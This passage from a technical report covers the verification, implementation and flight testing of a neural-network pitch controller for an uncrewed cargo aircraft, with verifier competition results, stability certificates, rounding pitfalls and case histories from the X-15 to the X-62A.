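The 35 failures turned out to be harmless. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so they can rank "clear" last even when the other aircraft is far away. The team later judged this behavior acceptable and the property itself mistaken. The failure in the last row was a real error, in which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. Safety nets can correct such errors at the table's grid points, but a proof also covers the points in between.

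### What verifiers could do by 2026

Researchers compare their tools every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, usually in a few seconds each and always within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The problems use the original ten properties, so they include those that Reluplex could not settle. The tools proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

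| Problem | Parameters per network | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component (Collins Aerospace) | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers chosen to be hard to verify | Not stated | 38 of 60 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with case-splitting and runs on a graphics processor. Its result on VGG-16 contradicts Levy and Perl's claim that exact verification becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. But difficulty also depends on the size of the input region. Each VGG-16 problem concerns small changes to a single picture, whereas the maker of the pitch controller wants properties that hold across much of the ODD. This should still be manageable because the controller has only 128 hidden units, less than half as many as each ACAS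 Xu network.

The 2026 competition also introduced a format that can describe properties relating two networks. After retraining a network, the maker could use it to ask whether the new network's elevator command ever differs from the old one's by more than half a degree, and where.

### From one command to a whole flight

Suppose the maker proves that, at high angles of attack, the network never pushes the nose up further when it is already rising fast. The network could still leave the elevator centred when the aircraft is at a 12-degree angle of attack and pitching up at 10 degrees per second. The property allows this, but if nothing else slows the rotation, the aircraft passes its 16-degree limit 0.4 seconds later.

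Closed-loop reachability analyses the network and the aircraft together. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes the procedure for a controller that holds each command until the next:

1. Engineers choose a set of starting states, such as all steady flight between 100 and 110 knots.
2. Bound propagation gives the range of commands that the network could issue in those states.
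3. The equations of motion give a set containing every state the aircraft could reach by the next command.
4. The calculation repeats from the new set.

The maker could use this to check the requirement that the network keep the angle of attack at or below 10 degrees in still air. If none of the sets contains a larger angle, the requirement holds for the starting states and length of flight covered.

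The main difficulty is that each set has to be slightly too large, because its exact shape is too complicated to calculate. If every step made the set 1% wider than necessary, an uncertainty of half a degree would grow to 0.8 degrees after one second, or 50 commands. After ten seconds it would reach 72 degrees, making the result useless even if the aircraft were safe. Exact analysis is possible in principle for ReLU controllers, but *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) explains that researchers often use cautious bounds instead because computing power is limited. Engineers can tighten the bounds by dividing the starting set into smaller pieces, but each piece needs its own calculation.

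Simpler formulas can also replace the network. In one VNN-COMP problem, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The tools checked whether its commands stay within a stated margin of a set of linear formulas, which are easier to analyze over successive time steps. Nine tools settled all 60 cases. A second network generates the camera images in this problem, so the proofs apply to real taxiing only if those images are realistic.

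### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state of the aircraft. If the function meets certain conditions, it proves a property of flights of any length without step-by-step simulation.

A Lyapunov function proves stability if it is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls as the aircraft moves. Suppose each command leaves between 80% and 95% of the previous pitch error e. The function V = e² then falls by at least 9.75% with each command, so the error keeps shrinking toward zero however long the flight lasts. For a real aircraft, V also has to include the pitch rate, because the nose can be at the right angle while still rotating quickly.

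A barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state that proves the system will never enter an unsafe state. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) gives three conditions that B must meet. It must be at least zero at every starting state and negative at every unsafe one. It may fall during flight, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

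The recoverable set in the run-time assurance design leads to a certificate of this kind for the backup. Without the switching delay, and while the nose is rising, the function is

B = 16 − α − q²/40

where α is the angle of attack and q is the pitch rate. If a is the rate at which q changes, B changes at a rate of −q − qa/20. The backup slows the rotation by 20 degrees per second every second, so a is −20 and the rate is −q + q = 0. B doesn't fall, so an aircraft that starts inside the set stays inside it. With ice on the tail, the elevator might manage only 15 degrees per second every second. The rate is then −0.25q, B falls, and the certificate no longer proves anything.

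Certificates for learned controllers are usually neural networks too. Researchers often train the certificate and the controller together, send both to a verifier, and add any counterexamples to the training data. They repeat this until the proof succeeds or they run out of time. Ladner and colleagues report results for two sets of certificates as well as the taxiing problem:

| Problem | State variables | Time covered by a full proof | Result | Average time limit per check |
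| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lyapunov function for a quadrotor moving in two dimensions | 6 | Unlimited | 68 checks passed, 12 failed | About 27 seconds |
| Safety certificates for common control tasks | 2 to 6 | Unlimited | 6 proved, 6 false | About 90 seconds |
| Taxiing from camera images | 2, plus 2 describing the image | One command | 59 checks passed, 1 failed | 15 minutes |

The quadrotor result is the closest to flight control. Each check covered a randomly chosen part of the state space, so the 68 successes don't prove stability for the whole region. The benchmark's designers also replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network to make the problem easier for the tools. Two tools settled all 80 checks, and no other tool settled more than nine.

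### Checking a certificate during flight

The time needed to prove a certificate for every possible state grows quickly with the number of variables. Suppose engineers check it on a grid with 100 values for each variable. Five variables give 10 billion points, which take less than three hours to check at a million points a second. If the engineers add the actuator's position, the centre of gravity and the gust speed as variables, the same check takes 317 years.

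An aircraft visits only a tiny share of those states on any flight. Henzinger and colleagues therefore propose a monitor that checks the certificate during flight. At each observation, it calculates a region containing every state the aircraft could soon reach and verifies the certificate there. If the check fails, the monitor issues a warning and can trigger a backup. The monitor doesn't need access to the controller.

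The monitor works only if it is fast enough. If it observes the aircraft every ε seconds and the backup needs h seconds of warning, each check has to look 2ε + h seconds ahead and finish within ε seconds. For the pitch controller, with ε = 0.02 seconds and a switching delay of h = 0.1 seconds, the monitor has to look 0.14 seconds ahead and finish each check within 0.02 seconds.

The length of this look-ahead strongly affects how often the monitor raises false alarms. The monitor has to allow for any elevator command because it cannot predict the network's output. If the elevator can change the pitch rate by 20 degrees per second every second, it can add 0.2 degrees to the angle of attack in 0.14 seconds. A look-ahead this short is acceptable if the certified region already leaves room for the backup to stop a rotation. Otherwise, the monitor might need 1.1 seconds of warning, in which time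 the elevator could add 13 degrees. The monitor would then raise an alarm even in level flight at 100 knots, where the angle of attack is 8 degrees.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite rendezvous and report that it detected violations with minimal overhead. Satellites usually approach each other slowly, so the result doesn't show that the method would be fast enough for a pitch loop.

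### What a proof depends on

All these closed-loop results depend on the equations of motion. If ice, a worn actuator or an incorrectly modelled fuel tank makes the real aircraft behave differently from those equations, the theorem still holds for the model but no longer applies to the aircraft. Engineers can allow for this by proving the property for a range of models, such as those with the elevator's effectiveness between 75% and 125% of its expected value. A wider range makes the sets grow faster, so the proof is more likely to fail.

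A proof also covers only the properties that someone wrote down. Proving that the controller met the maker's first tracking requirement would not have revealed that the nose dropped after a 15-degree change in the requested pitch. Each failure that adaptive stress testing finds may suggest a new property to prove.

### When rounding defeats a proof

Most verifiers model calculations with exact real numbers, but a flight computer rounds after almost every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an alternative to ReLU that calculates x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, a larger input never gives a smaller output, but in 32-bit arithmetic an input of 15 gives 0.9375 and an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. A mathematically valid proof that the output never decreases would therefore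 not hold for the program.

The order of operations matters too. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. It gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, or in 32-bit arithmetic if the subtraction is done first. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) used such differences to build networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but badly on a chosen computer. All the verifiers it tested were vulnerable. *TAO* (2025) lists more ordinary causes of differing outputs, including software that merges several operations into one and schedulers that change the order of a sum.

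Proofs can still be useful for the pitch controller despite these findings. A flight computer can run the same instructions in the same order every time, which removes the random variation common on graphics processors. The maker can also leave a margin for rounding error. To show that the elevator command never exceeds 20 degrees, it could prove a limit of 19.9 degrees in exact arithmetic and then show that rounding adds less than 0.1 degrees.

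The output layer adds 64 products and a bias. In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error is at most about 65 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of the absolute values of those terms. If that sum is 100 degrees, the error is at most 0.0004 degrees. Rounding errors from the hidden layers add to this, after the later weights enlarge or reduce them. This calculation would also expose a trap based on huge numbers, since two terms of 2²⁴ raise the bound to about 130 degrees.

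In principle, engineers could avoid the gap by verifying the C code directly, with tools that model the computer's arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 small programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so roughly a fifth of their answers were wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. For now, proving the property in exact arithmetic and bounding the rounding error separately seems more practical.

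### Preserving the model's meaning

The trained model goes through several conversions before it becomes flight code. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA propose a way to control the differences these conversions can introduce. Their method follows the draft joint standard ED-324, which places a written model description between training and implementation. This description must define every operation and how the operations fit together, so that the software team has a complete specification. Valot and colleagues base it on ONNX, a widely used file format for neural networks.

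They then set an error budget for the implementation. Suppose the elevator command may differ from the correct one by at most 0.5 degrees, and the trained model's worst error on the test set is 0.42 degrees. The flight code may then differ from the trained model by at most 0.08 degrees. If the trained model's worst error is already 0.5 degrees, the flight code has to match the model exactly.

The budget depends on how precisely the description specifies the calculation. Valot and colleagues define four levels:

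| Level | What the description specifies |
| --- | --- |
| SL0 | The mathematical formulas |
| SL1 | The number formats as well, and what happens when a result is too large for them |
| SL2 | The order of every addition and multiplication as well |
| SL3 | The processor's registers, arithmetic units and rounding as well, so that outputs match bit for bit |

A higher level leaves less room for differences but is harder to achieve. At SL3, even a compiler update can be a problem. Many processors can multiply and add in a single instruction that rounds once instead of twice. A new compiler version may start using that instruction, which changes some outputs in the last digit even though the source code is the same. The maker should keep the compiler version and settings fixed, and compare outputs again after any change.

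The researchers applied the method to industrial examples and found that converted models could keep the required properties, even with less precise numbers or on embedded hardware. But they measure differences on a data set, so the method alone doesn't carry over a proof that covers every input. Their budget for the mean squared error also appears too small, because it depends on the model's average error, in which positive and negative errors cancel. Suppose a model is wrong by +0.4 degrees on one input and −0.4 on another, and conversion moves each error 0.1 degrees further from zero. The mean squared error rises by 0.09, but the formula allows for only 0.01.

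Quantisation, which stores numbers in fewer bits, changes a network much more than ordinary rounding does. Suppose the weights in the second hidden layer lie between −1 and 1, and the values entering it reach 10. Storing the weights in 8 bits shifts each one by up to 0.004, so a sum over 64 inputs could shift by up to 2.5. With 16 bits, the sum would shift by at most 0.01. If the maker quantises the network, it should verify the quantised version. The pitch network needs only about 19 kB in 32-bit numbers, so the maker has little reason to quantise it.

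### Worst-case execution time

The flight computer has to deliver each elevator command on time, even in the slowest case. Engineers therefore have to establish the program's worst-case execution time, the upper limit on how long it can take to run, for the actual processor.

This is one of the few tasks that are easier with a neural network than with much hand-written software. The pitch network performs 4,544 multiplications for every command, whatever the aircraft is doing. At 10 million multiplications and additions a second, which is slow for a modern processor, they take 0.45 milliseconds. If each parameter took another 100 nanoseconds to load from memory, that would add 0.47 milliseconds. The total would be less than a twentieth of the 20 milliseconds between commands.

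On a multicore processor, programs on other cores can delay memory access, so engineers have to limit that interference or include it in the timing calculation. Checking a certificate in flight is harder to time because the number of cases to check can depend on where the aircraft is. The monitor should treat a check that runs out of time as failed.

### Qualifying the tools

A verifier is itself software and may contain mistakes. If developers rely on a tool's output without checking it by other means, DO-178C requires them to qualify the tool, and a companion document, DO-330, describes how. There are five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. The level depends on the harm the tool could do and on the assurance level of the flight software:

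| Tool | Possible harm | Flight software at level A | Flight software at level C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Converter from the trained model to C code | Inserts an error | TQL-1 | TQL-3 |
| Verifier whose proofs also replace other checks | Misses an error | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |

Run-time assurance therefore also reduces the work of qualifying the tools, because the network can be at level C. The maker could also avoid qualifying the converter by checking its output. For the pitch network, a programmer can write the three lines of arithmetic by hand, and a simple comparison can confirm that the parameters are unchanged.

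The competition results show why verifiers need scrutiny. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. These counts include violations reported without a valid counterexample, which are less dangerous than false proofs. False proofs can also go unnoticed. On one set of image problems, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT may be better at this kind of network, but the organisers had no independent answers to check its results against, and the benchmark's designers warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools.

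Rounding can make it unclear which tool is right. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a limit only within a small tolerance, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. In 2026, the organisers required inputs to satisfy the stated conditions exactly and recalculated the outputs with a fixed version of standard software. They acknowledge that results in borderline cases can still depend on how a computer runs the network.

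The tool in second place, Vibecheck, had no incorrect results. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. The stricter qualification levels require evidence of how a tool was developed, which could be hard to provide for a program written this way.

A verifier that writes out its proof would avoid much of this problem, because a small, separate program could check each step and only that program would need qualification. The maker could then use whichever verifier was fastest, including one written by an AI. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require such proofs from every tool.

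## Testing in flight

If the maker of the cargo aircraft has the aerodynamics wrong, its simulated flights and proofs will contain the same error. Flight testing can expose the error, but in flight a bad elevator command can destroy the aircraft. The maker therefore first flies the network without letting it move the elevator, then gives it more authority only while the results match predictions.

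### From the simulator to full authority

For the pitch controller, the programme might have five stages:

1. **Simulation.** The frozen network flies every planned test in the simulator, so that engineers have a prediction to compare with each flight.
2. **Hardware in the loop.** The network runs on the aircraft's own computer, while a simulator supplies the sensor signals and responds to the elevator commands.
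3. **Shadow flight.** A conventional controller flies the aircraft. The network computes commands from the same sensors, but they go only to a recorder.
4. **Limited authority.** The network corrects the conventional command by up to 2 degrees, in steady flight at 150 knots and 8,000 feet over an empty range.
5. **Expansion.** Engineers widen the speeds, manoeuvres and authority, one at a time.

For the second stage, *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes a simple method that NASA used on a research F-15. The team ran the same test case in the design software, then as C code on an ordinary computer, and finally on the flight computer. The last result never matched exactly because the aircraft's data bus carried 64-bit numbers as 16-bit ones, so the team had to decide how large a difference to accept. If the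 pitch controller's commands, which range from −20 to 20 degrees, are sent as 16-bit numbers, the smallest step is about 0.0006 degrees, so rounding would not explain a mismatch of 0.05 degrees.

Shadow flights are a cheap way to find late sensor readings, inputs outside the ODD and false alarms from the monitor. At the rate assumed earlier of one false alarm every 56 hours, 100 hours of shadow flying should produce about two. But the network's commands don't move the aircraft, so these flights don't test how it responds to their effects. Suppose it commands 0.2 degrees more elevator than the conventional controller. If each degree of elevator changes the pitch rate by 1 degree per second every second, the difference would move the nose by 2.5 degrees in five seconds. The network would probably correct this, but the recording can't show whether it would.

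The fourth stage starts at 150 knots, well above the stall speed and well below the top speed. The aircraft also has to be high enough to recover from a failure. If a failure left it descending at 150 feet per second and the backup took 15 seconds to level off, the aircraft could lose 2,250 feet.

Expansion takes most of the flights. Five speeds, three altitudes, three centres of gravity and four groups of manoeuvres make 180 test points, or 18 flights at ten points each. Before the first flight, the team writes down what would stop the programme, for example:

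- The monitor takes control when the team did not plan for it to.
- The angle of attack peaks more than 1 degree above the prediction.
- The measured gain margin falls below 6 decibels.
- More than one sensor reading in 1,000 arrives late.

After a stop, the team has to explain the result before it flies that point again or moves to a harder one.

### The X-15 accident

Engineers had reason to be careful with self-adjusting controllers long before anyone flew a neural network. NASA's X-15 rocket plane climbed from thick air almost into space and came back within minutes. *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System*, by the staff of NASA's Flight Research Center, reports that dynamic pressure (the pressure of the oncoming air) ranged from almost zero to about 1,889 pounds per square foot. The force on a control surface is proportional to this pressure, so a gain that suited 100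 pounds per square foot would be about 19 times too strong at the top of the range.

The third X-15 used the MH-96, a Honeywell system that adjusted the gains of the inner loop in flight. It raised the gain until the control surfaces began a small, rapid oscillation, then held it near that level. The method works only if the actuators can keep up. An actuator that moves at up to 60 degrees per second can't swing 10 degrees in each direction once a second, because that requires 63 degrees per second at the fastest point. It falls behind, and the added delay makes the oscillation worse. The Flight Research Center's staff had encountered both actuator rate limiting and structural resonance while preparing the system for flight.

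On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams lost control of the X-15 at 230,000 feet and close to Mach 5, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*. The aircraft spun, then came out of the spin into a steep inverted dive. Seven seconds later, its MH-96 flight controller began a sustained oscillation, which kept the controller from lowering the gain as the air thickened. The pitching grew more violent until the aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

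The adaptive system did not start the emergency. The X-15 had drifted far off its heading near the top of its climb, which investigators blamed on distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo. But the oscillation began after the spin had ended, when Adams might still have recovered.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later reproduced the behaviour using detailed models of the aircraft and the MH-96. The caption to Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that blamed a "stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". In other words, the controller was stable under its designers' assumptions but could not tolerate conditions that departed too far from them. A stability proof for a neural network can have the same weakness if it leaves out the actuator's speed limit.

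*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* describes the crash as the only fatal one involving a crewed aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. This offers limited reassurance because few crewed vehicles have used such control. Research on adaptive control declined after the crash.

### Learning in flight on the NF-15B

NASA returned to the idea in its Intelligent Flight Control System project, which used the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15, to test ways of keeping a damaged aircraft controllable. The first generation combined a network trained before flight on the aircraft's aerodynamics with another that learned how damage changed them. In 2006, the project began flying a second generation, Gen2, which learned directly from errors in the aircraft's response. Because Gen2 learned online in the inner loop, it belonged to the class of controllers that the FAA now expects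 to leave in research for years.

A conventional control law tried to make the aircraft respond like an ideal reference model, and three small networks added corrections for pitch, roll and yaw. NASA had simplified each network until it only multiplied its inputs by weights and added the results. Together they had 23 weights, compared with the pitch controller's 4,673 parameters. Eighty times a second, the system changed each weight by

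−G × (error × input + L × |error| × weight) × 0.0125

Here G sets the speed of learning, and the term with L pulls large weights back towards zero. The designers also capped the weights and added dead zones, so that the networks ignored errors below certain thresholds. They set these thresholds at 120% of the errors they saw in simulator flights of a healthy aircraft.

The networks ran on a single processor, so the team had to assume it could send the worst possible command at any time. The conventional control laws ran on four redundant channels, whose monitors switched the networks off if the aircraft left a permitted range. The pilot wanted any switch-off to change the vertical load by no more than 2 g.

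Larson and colleagues describe a test of this protection with a nose-up hardover, which is a sudden and sustained full command. The monitor switched the network off at 6 g, as designed, but the aircraft's momentum carried the load to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the monitor never acted because the sideways acceleration didn't reach its limit. The team then added a "floating limiter" to restrain erroneous network commands, and the peak fell to about 2.3 g. The original monitor used a fixed limit and ignored how fast the load was rising, the same fault as in a pitch monitor that switches at a fixed angle of attack.

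#### Making the aircraft less stable

The NF-15B had canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing that moved with the angle of attack to keep the aircraft balanced. The team could make the aircraft less stable in steps by reversing that movement and then strengthening it. Bosworth reports in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that pilots flew each step first with the controller's learning off and then with it on. At each step they began with small taps on the controls and went on to full rolls and turns at 3 g and 4 g. They finished with a frequency sweep, moving the stick back and forth faster and faster so that engineers could calculate the stability margins.

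An aircraft like this needs active control to stay stable, so the table shows how far the control loop's gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable.

| Canard setting | Possible fall in gain, learning off | Learning on | Phase margin, learning off | Learning on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
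| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not yet flown | 12° | Not yet flown |

At −1.5, learning restored nearly all of the phase margin that the simulated damage had removed, which is good evidence that it helped. The first column also shows why a programme should widen its tests in small steps. A team that went straight from −0.5 to −1.75 would have had no warning of how quickly the margin was shrinking.

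But when the pilot repeated the frequency sweep at −1.5, the weights kept changing, and one reached its cap. The loop's gain rose further, which reduced the margin at high frequencies and could eventually have made the airframe vibrate. Bosworth had to hold the weights at their average values during the sweep to calculate margins, so the results describe a fixed approximation to a controller that was still changing. A frozen network like the pitch controller avoids this problem.

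#### Freezing a tail surface

The team also simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. With the left one jammed, a pitch command produced half the expected pitching force and also rolled the aircraft. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) report how two pilots rated precise formation flying on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). A rating below 4 is satisfactory.

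| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot | Learning off | Learning on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its normal position | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| Its normal position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in both |

Pilot A's first two ratings show how hard it is to measure an improvement. The network's learning was off for both flights, but the rating improved from 5 to 3 because the pilot had learned to fly the damaged aircraft. If learning had been on for the second flight, the network might have been credited with the improvement.

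Pilot B's ratings of 7 came from a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses got out of step and reinforced each other. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced it mainly to one weight that fed roll commands into pitch. Another weight could have compensated, but its learning rule ignored errors within a dead zone, and the roll errors stayed within it even during the oscillation. The dead zone's threshold was sensible for a healthy aircraft but too large for the damaged one. The engineers could find the cause by changing one weight at a time in a model because there were only 23, and doing the same with 4,673 would be far harder.

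Burken, Hanson and colleagues found a deeper fault in the design, reported in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*. Signals took 0.05 to 0.06 seconds to pass between the networks and the flight computer, so every stick movement caused a temporary error. The learning rule responded by increasing a weight that raised the gain. When the gain was high enough, the aircraft oscillated, and the larger errors this produced raised the weight faster. The MH-96 had different electronics and no neural network, but it also had problems because it couldn't lower its gain during an oscillation.

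The next version, Gen2a, removed the input responsible, used smaller dead zones and learned more slowly during violent manoeuvres. In one roll manoeuvre with the jammed stabilator, the largest error in roll rate was about 7 degrees per second, compared with 14 without learning. With the stabilator frozen at its normal position, the average rating was 4 without learning, 5 with Gen2 and 3 with Gen2a. Those averages come from very few flights. The 5 appears to be the average of one 3 and one 7, and Burken and colleagues say that a definitive rating would need more data.

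### The X-62A and air combat

More recent programmes have moved learning out of the inner loop. The X-62A, or VISTA, is an F-16 whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used it for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme to fly AI agents that had fought only in simulators. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) dates the first flights to December 2022. The agents decided where the aircraft should go, and a conventional flight control system moved the control surfaces.

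DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights up to September 2023, when the X-62A first flew against a crewed F-16. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the agents began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. FLYING Magazine reports that the agents followed all the training rules that pilots must follow in practice combat.

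Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off, and AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that they never had to. But if the aircraft were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they would have covered the last 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, too fast for a pilot who needed two seconds to notice a wrong turn and react. At that distance, safety depended more on the separation built into each exercise, any automatic limits and the gradual build-up of earlier tests.

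The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the programme's 21 flights, an average of about 4,800 lines per flight. It even uploaded some agents while the aircraft was in the air, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). The conventional layer seems to have protected the aircraft well enough to allow such frequent changes, but the changes also mean that the flights did not all test the same controller.

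Officials declined to tell Defense News how often the X-62A had won. They said the purpose was to show that they could test such agents safely, and the flights support that claim. In May 2024 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the aircraft while an agent flew it at more than 550 miles per hour, as Copp (2024) describes in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*. The ride showed the Air Force's confidence in the arrangement but added only one flight to the evidence.

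#### What followed ACE

The Air Force then began upgrading the X-62A's sensors and computers. In April 2026, agents used live data from an infrared sensor to fly 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights, as D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. In *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, Kohler describes a parallel programme that put an outside company's agent on the aircraft and tested stricter safety rules to keep an autonomous aircraft within its users' limits. Kohler doesn't say how developers produced the agents, so these flights may not be evidence about learned control.

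By July 2026, an AI agent was also flying an ordinary F-16 that the Air Force had modified under a programme called VENOM. DARPA (2026) says the added equipment controls the aircraft without any change to its core software, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. The airworthiness evidence for the original flight control software should therefore mostly remain valid, but engineers still have to show that the new connection can't send the original software commands it was never designed to receive. DARPA plans to use the VENOM aircraft to test several agents in combat beyond visual range, and later in multi-aircraft formations.

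### Centaur on the Gripen E

European companies ran a similar test in 2025. The German company Helsing developed an agent called Centaur for combat beyond visual range, and the Swedish manufacturer Saab installed it in a Gripen E fighter. GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet* reports that Helsing trains Centaur by reinforcement learning.

Centaur made three flights between 28 May and 3 June. Saab (2025) says that Centaur controlled the Gripen through complex manoeuvres and signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight it faced a crewed Gripen D, with simulated weapons, according to The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. The companies also varied the mission and withheld important data to test how Centaur responded. A safety pilot was on board throughout.

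As on the X-62A, the learned agent commanded a conventional flight control system. Combat beyond visual range also gives a safety pilot more time than a dogfight does. Two aircraft 40 miles apart and closing at 1,200 miles per hour take two minutes to meet. However, Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* describes the aircraft as a production-standard Gripen E flying in Swedish civil airspace, whereas the X-62A is a one-off test aircraft. Saab presents the flights as proof that it can update the Gripen's software quickly without neglecting safety. Janes reported in June 2025 that more tests would follow.

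### What the authorities accepted

All four programmes were experiments, and none needed the approval an aircraft needs for ordinary civil service. Each relied on a narrower judgement that a particular aircraft could fly specific tests with specific safeguards.

| Programme | Learned or adaptive part | Who or what could take over | What the responsible body accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-15 | Inner-loop gains | The pilot | Research flights on one of the three aircraft |
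| NF-15B | Inner-loop corrections | The pilot, or monitors that restored the conventional laws | NASA test flights within limited speeds, altitudes and loads |
| X-62A under ACE | Flight path and tactics | A safety pilot | US Air Force tests with gradually harder manoeuvres |
| Gripen E with Centaur | Manoeuvres and tactics | A safety pilot | Test flights under a contract with Sweden's defence procurement agency |

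James Valpiani led the US Air Force Test Pilot School during the ACE flights. Breaking Defense reports his concern that an aircraft controlled by machine learning had no route to flight certification, even after the school had flown one.

The maker of the cargo aircraft could likewise seek an experimental certificate from the FAA or a permit to fly from EASA for its tests. But all four programmes above relied on a pilot on board as the last safeguard. An uncrewed aircraft would need its monitor and backup to work from the first flight on which the network could move the elevator. The maker could reduce the risk by first installing the network in a crewed aircraft that can imitate the cargo aircraft's handling, as the X-62A can imitate other types.

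### What a few dozen flights can show

If all 21 ACE flights had used the same software in comparable conditions, then with no takeovers, testers could claim with 95% confidence only that a pilot would need to take over on fewer than about 13% of flights. For three flights, like Centaur's, the limit is 63%. If the ACE flights lasted an average of 1.5 hours, they totalled about 32 hours. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour through flight tests alone would take about 95 million times as long.

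Safety pilots also make a clean record harder to interpret. If a pilot takes over early, the test team cannot learn whether the controller would have recovered. The team also learns little about what happens when the controller fails if the pilot never takes over. The LeLaR satellite experiment had the same limitation, since nothing triggered its Safety Cage. Test teams therefore need to cause some failures deliberately, as NASA did with its hardover command.

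A conventional airliner doesn't fly for 3 billion hours before approval either, but its maker has other evidence that the software is sound. The maker of the pitch controller has to replace part of that evidence, and a few dozen successful flights aren't enough to replace it. Flights with a conventional inner loop also provide little evidence about a network that moves the elevator directly.

Flights are more useful for checking the simulator that produced the rest of the evidence. Suppose the maker flies its 180 test points and compares the highest angle of attack at each with the simulator's prediction. If the measured peaks average 0.1 degrees higher, with a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees, a cautious engineer might add 1 degree to every simulated peak. A network that reached 9.4 degrees in simulation would then count as reaching 10.4 and no longer meet its 10-degree requirement.

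## What pilots and remote operators can be relied on to do

The cargo aircraft has no pilot on board, so its maker would like to tell the authority that the remote pilot will deal with any error the network makes. Whether the remote pilot can do this depends mainly on how quickly a failure becomes dangerous.

### How much time a failure leaves

With the delays assumed earlier, the remote pilot needs three seconds to respond, one of them because of the link. If the pitch network makes the aircraft unstable, so that any disturbance in pitch doubles every 0.5 seconds, the disturbance doubles six times before the response arrives:

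growth = 2^(3/0.5) = 2⁶ = 64

A disturbance of a quarter of a degree, which is hard to notice, grows to 16 degrees before a remote pilot can respond. A pilot on board, with no link delay, would still face 4 degrees. The remote pilot could catch the motion before it grew more than fourfold only if the motion took at least 1.5 seconds to double.

A learned path planner usually leaves more time:

| Failure | Time until harm | Time left after the pilot's three seconds |
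| --- | --- | --- |
| The inner loop becomes unstable, starting from 0.25 degrees | 3 seconds to reach 16 degrees | None |
| The planner turns towards a ridge 5 nautical miles away, at 150 knots | 2 minutes | 117 seconds |
| The planner continues an approach to a blocked runway, from 400 feet | 45 seconds | 42 seconds |
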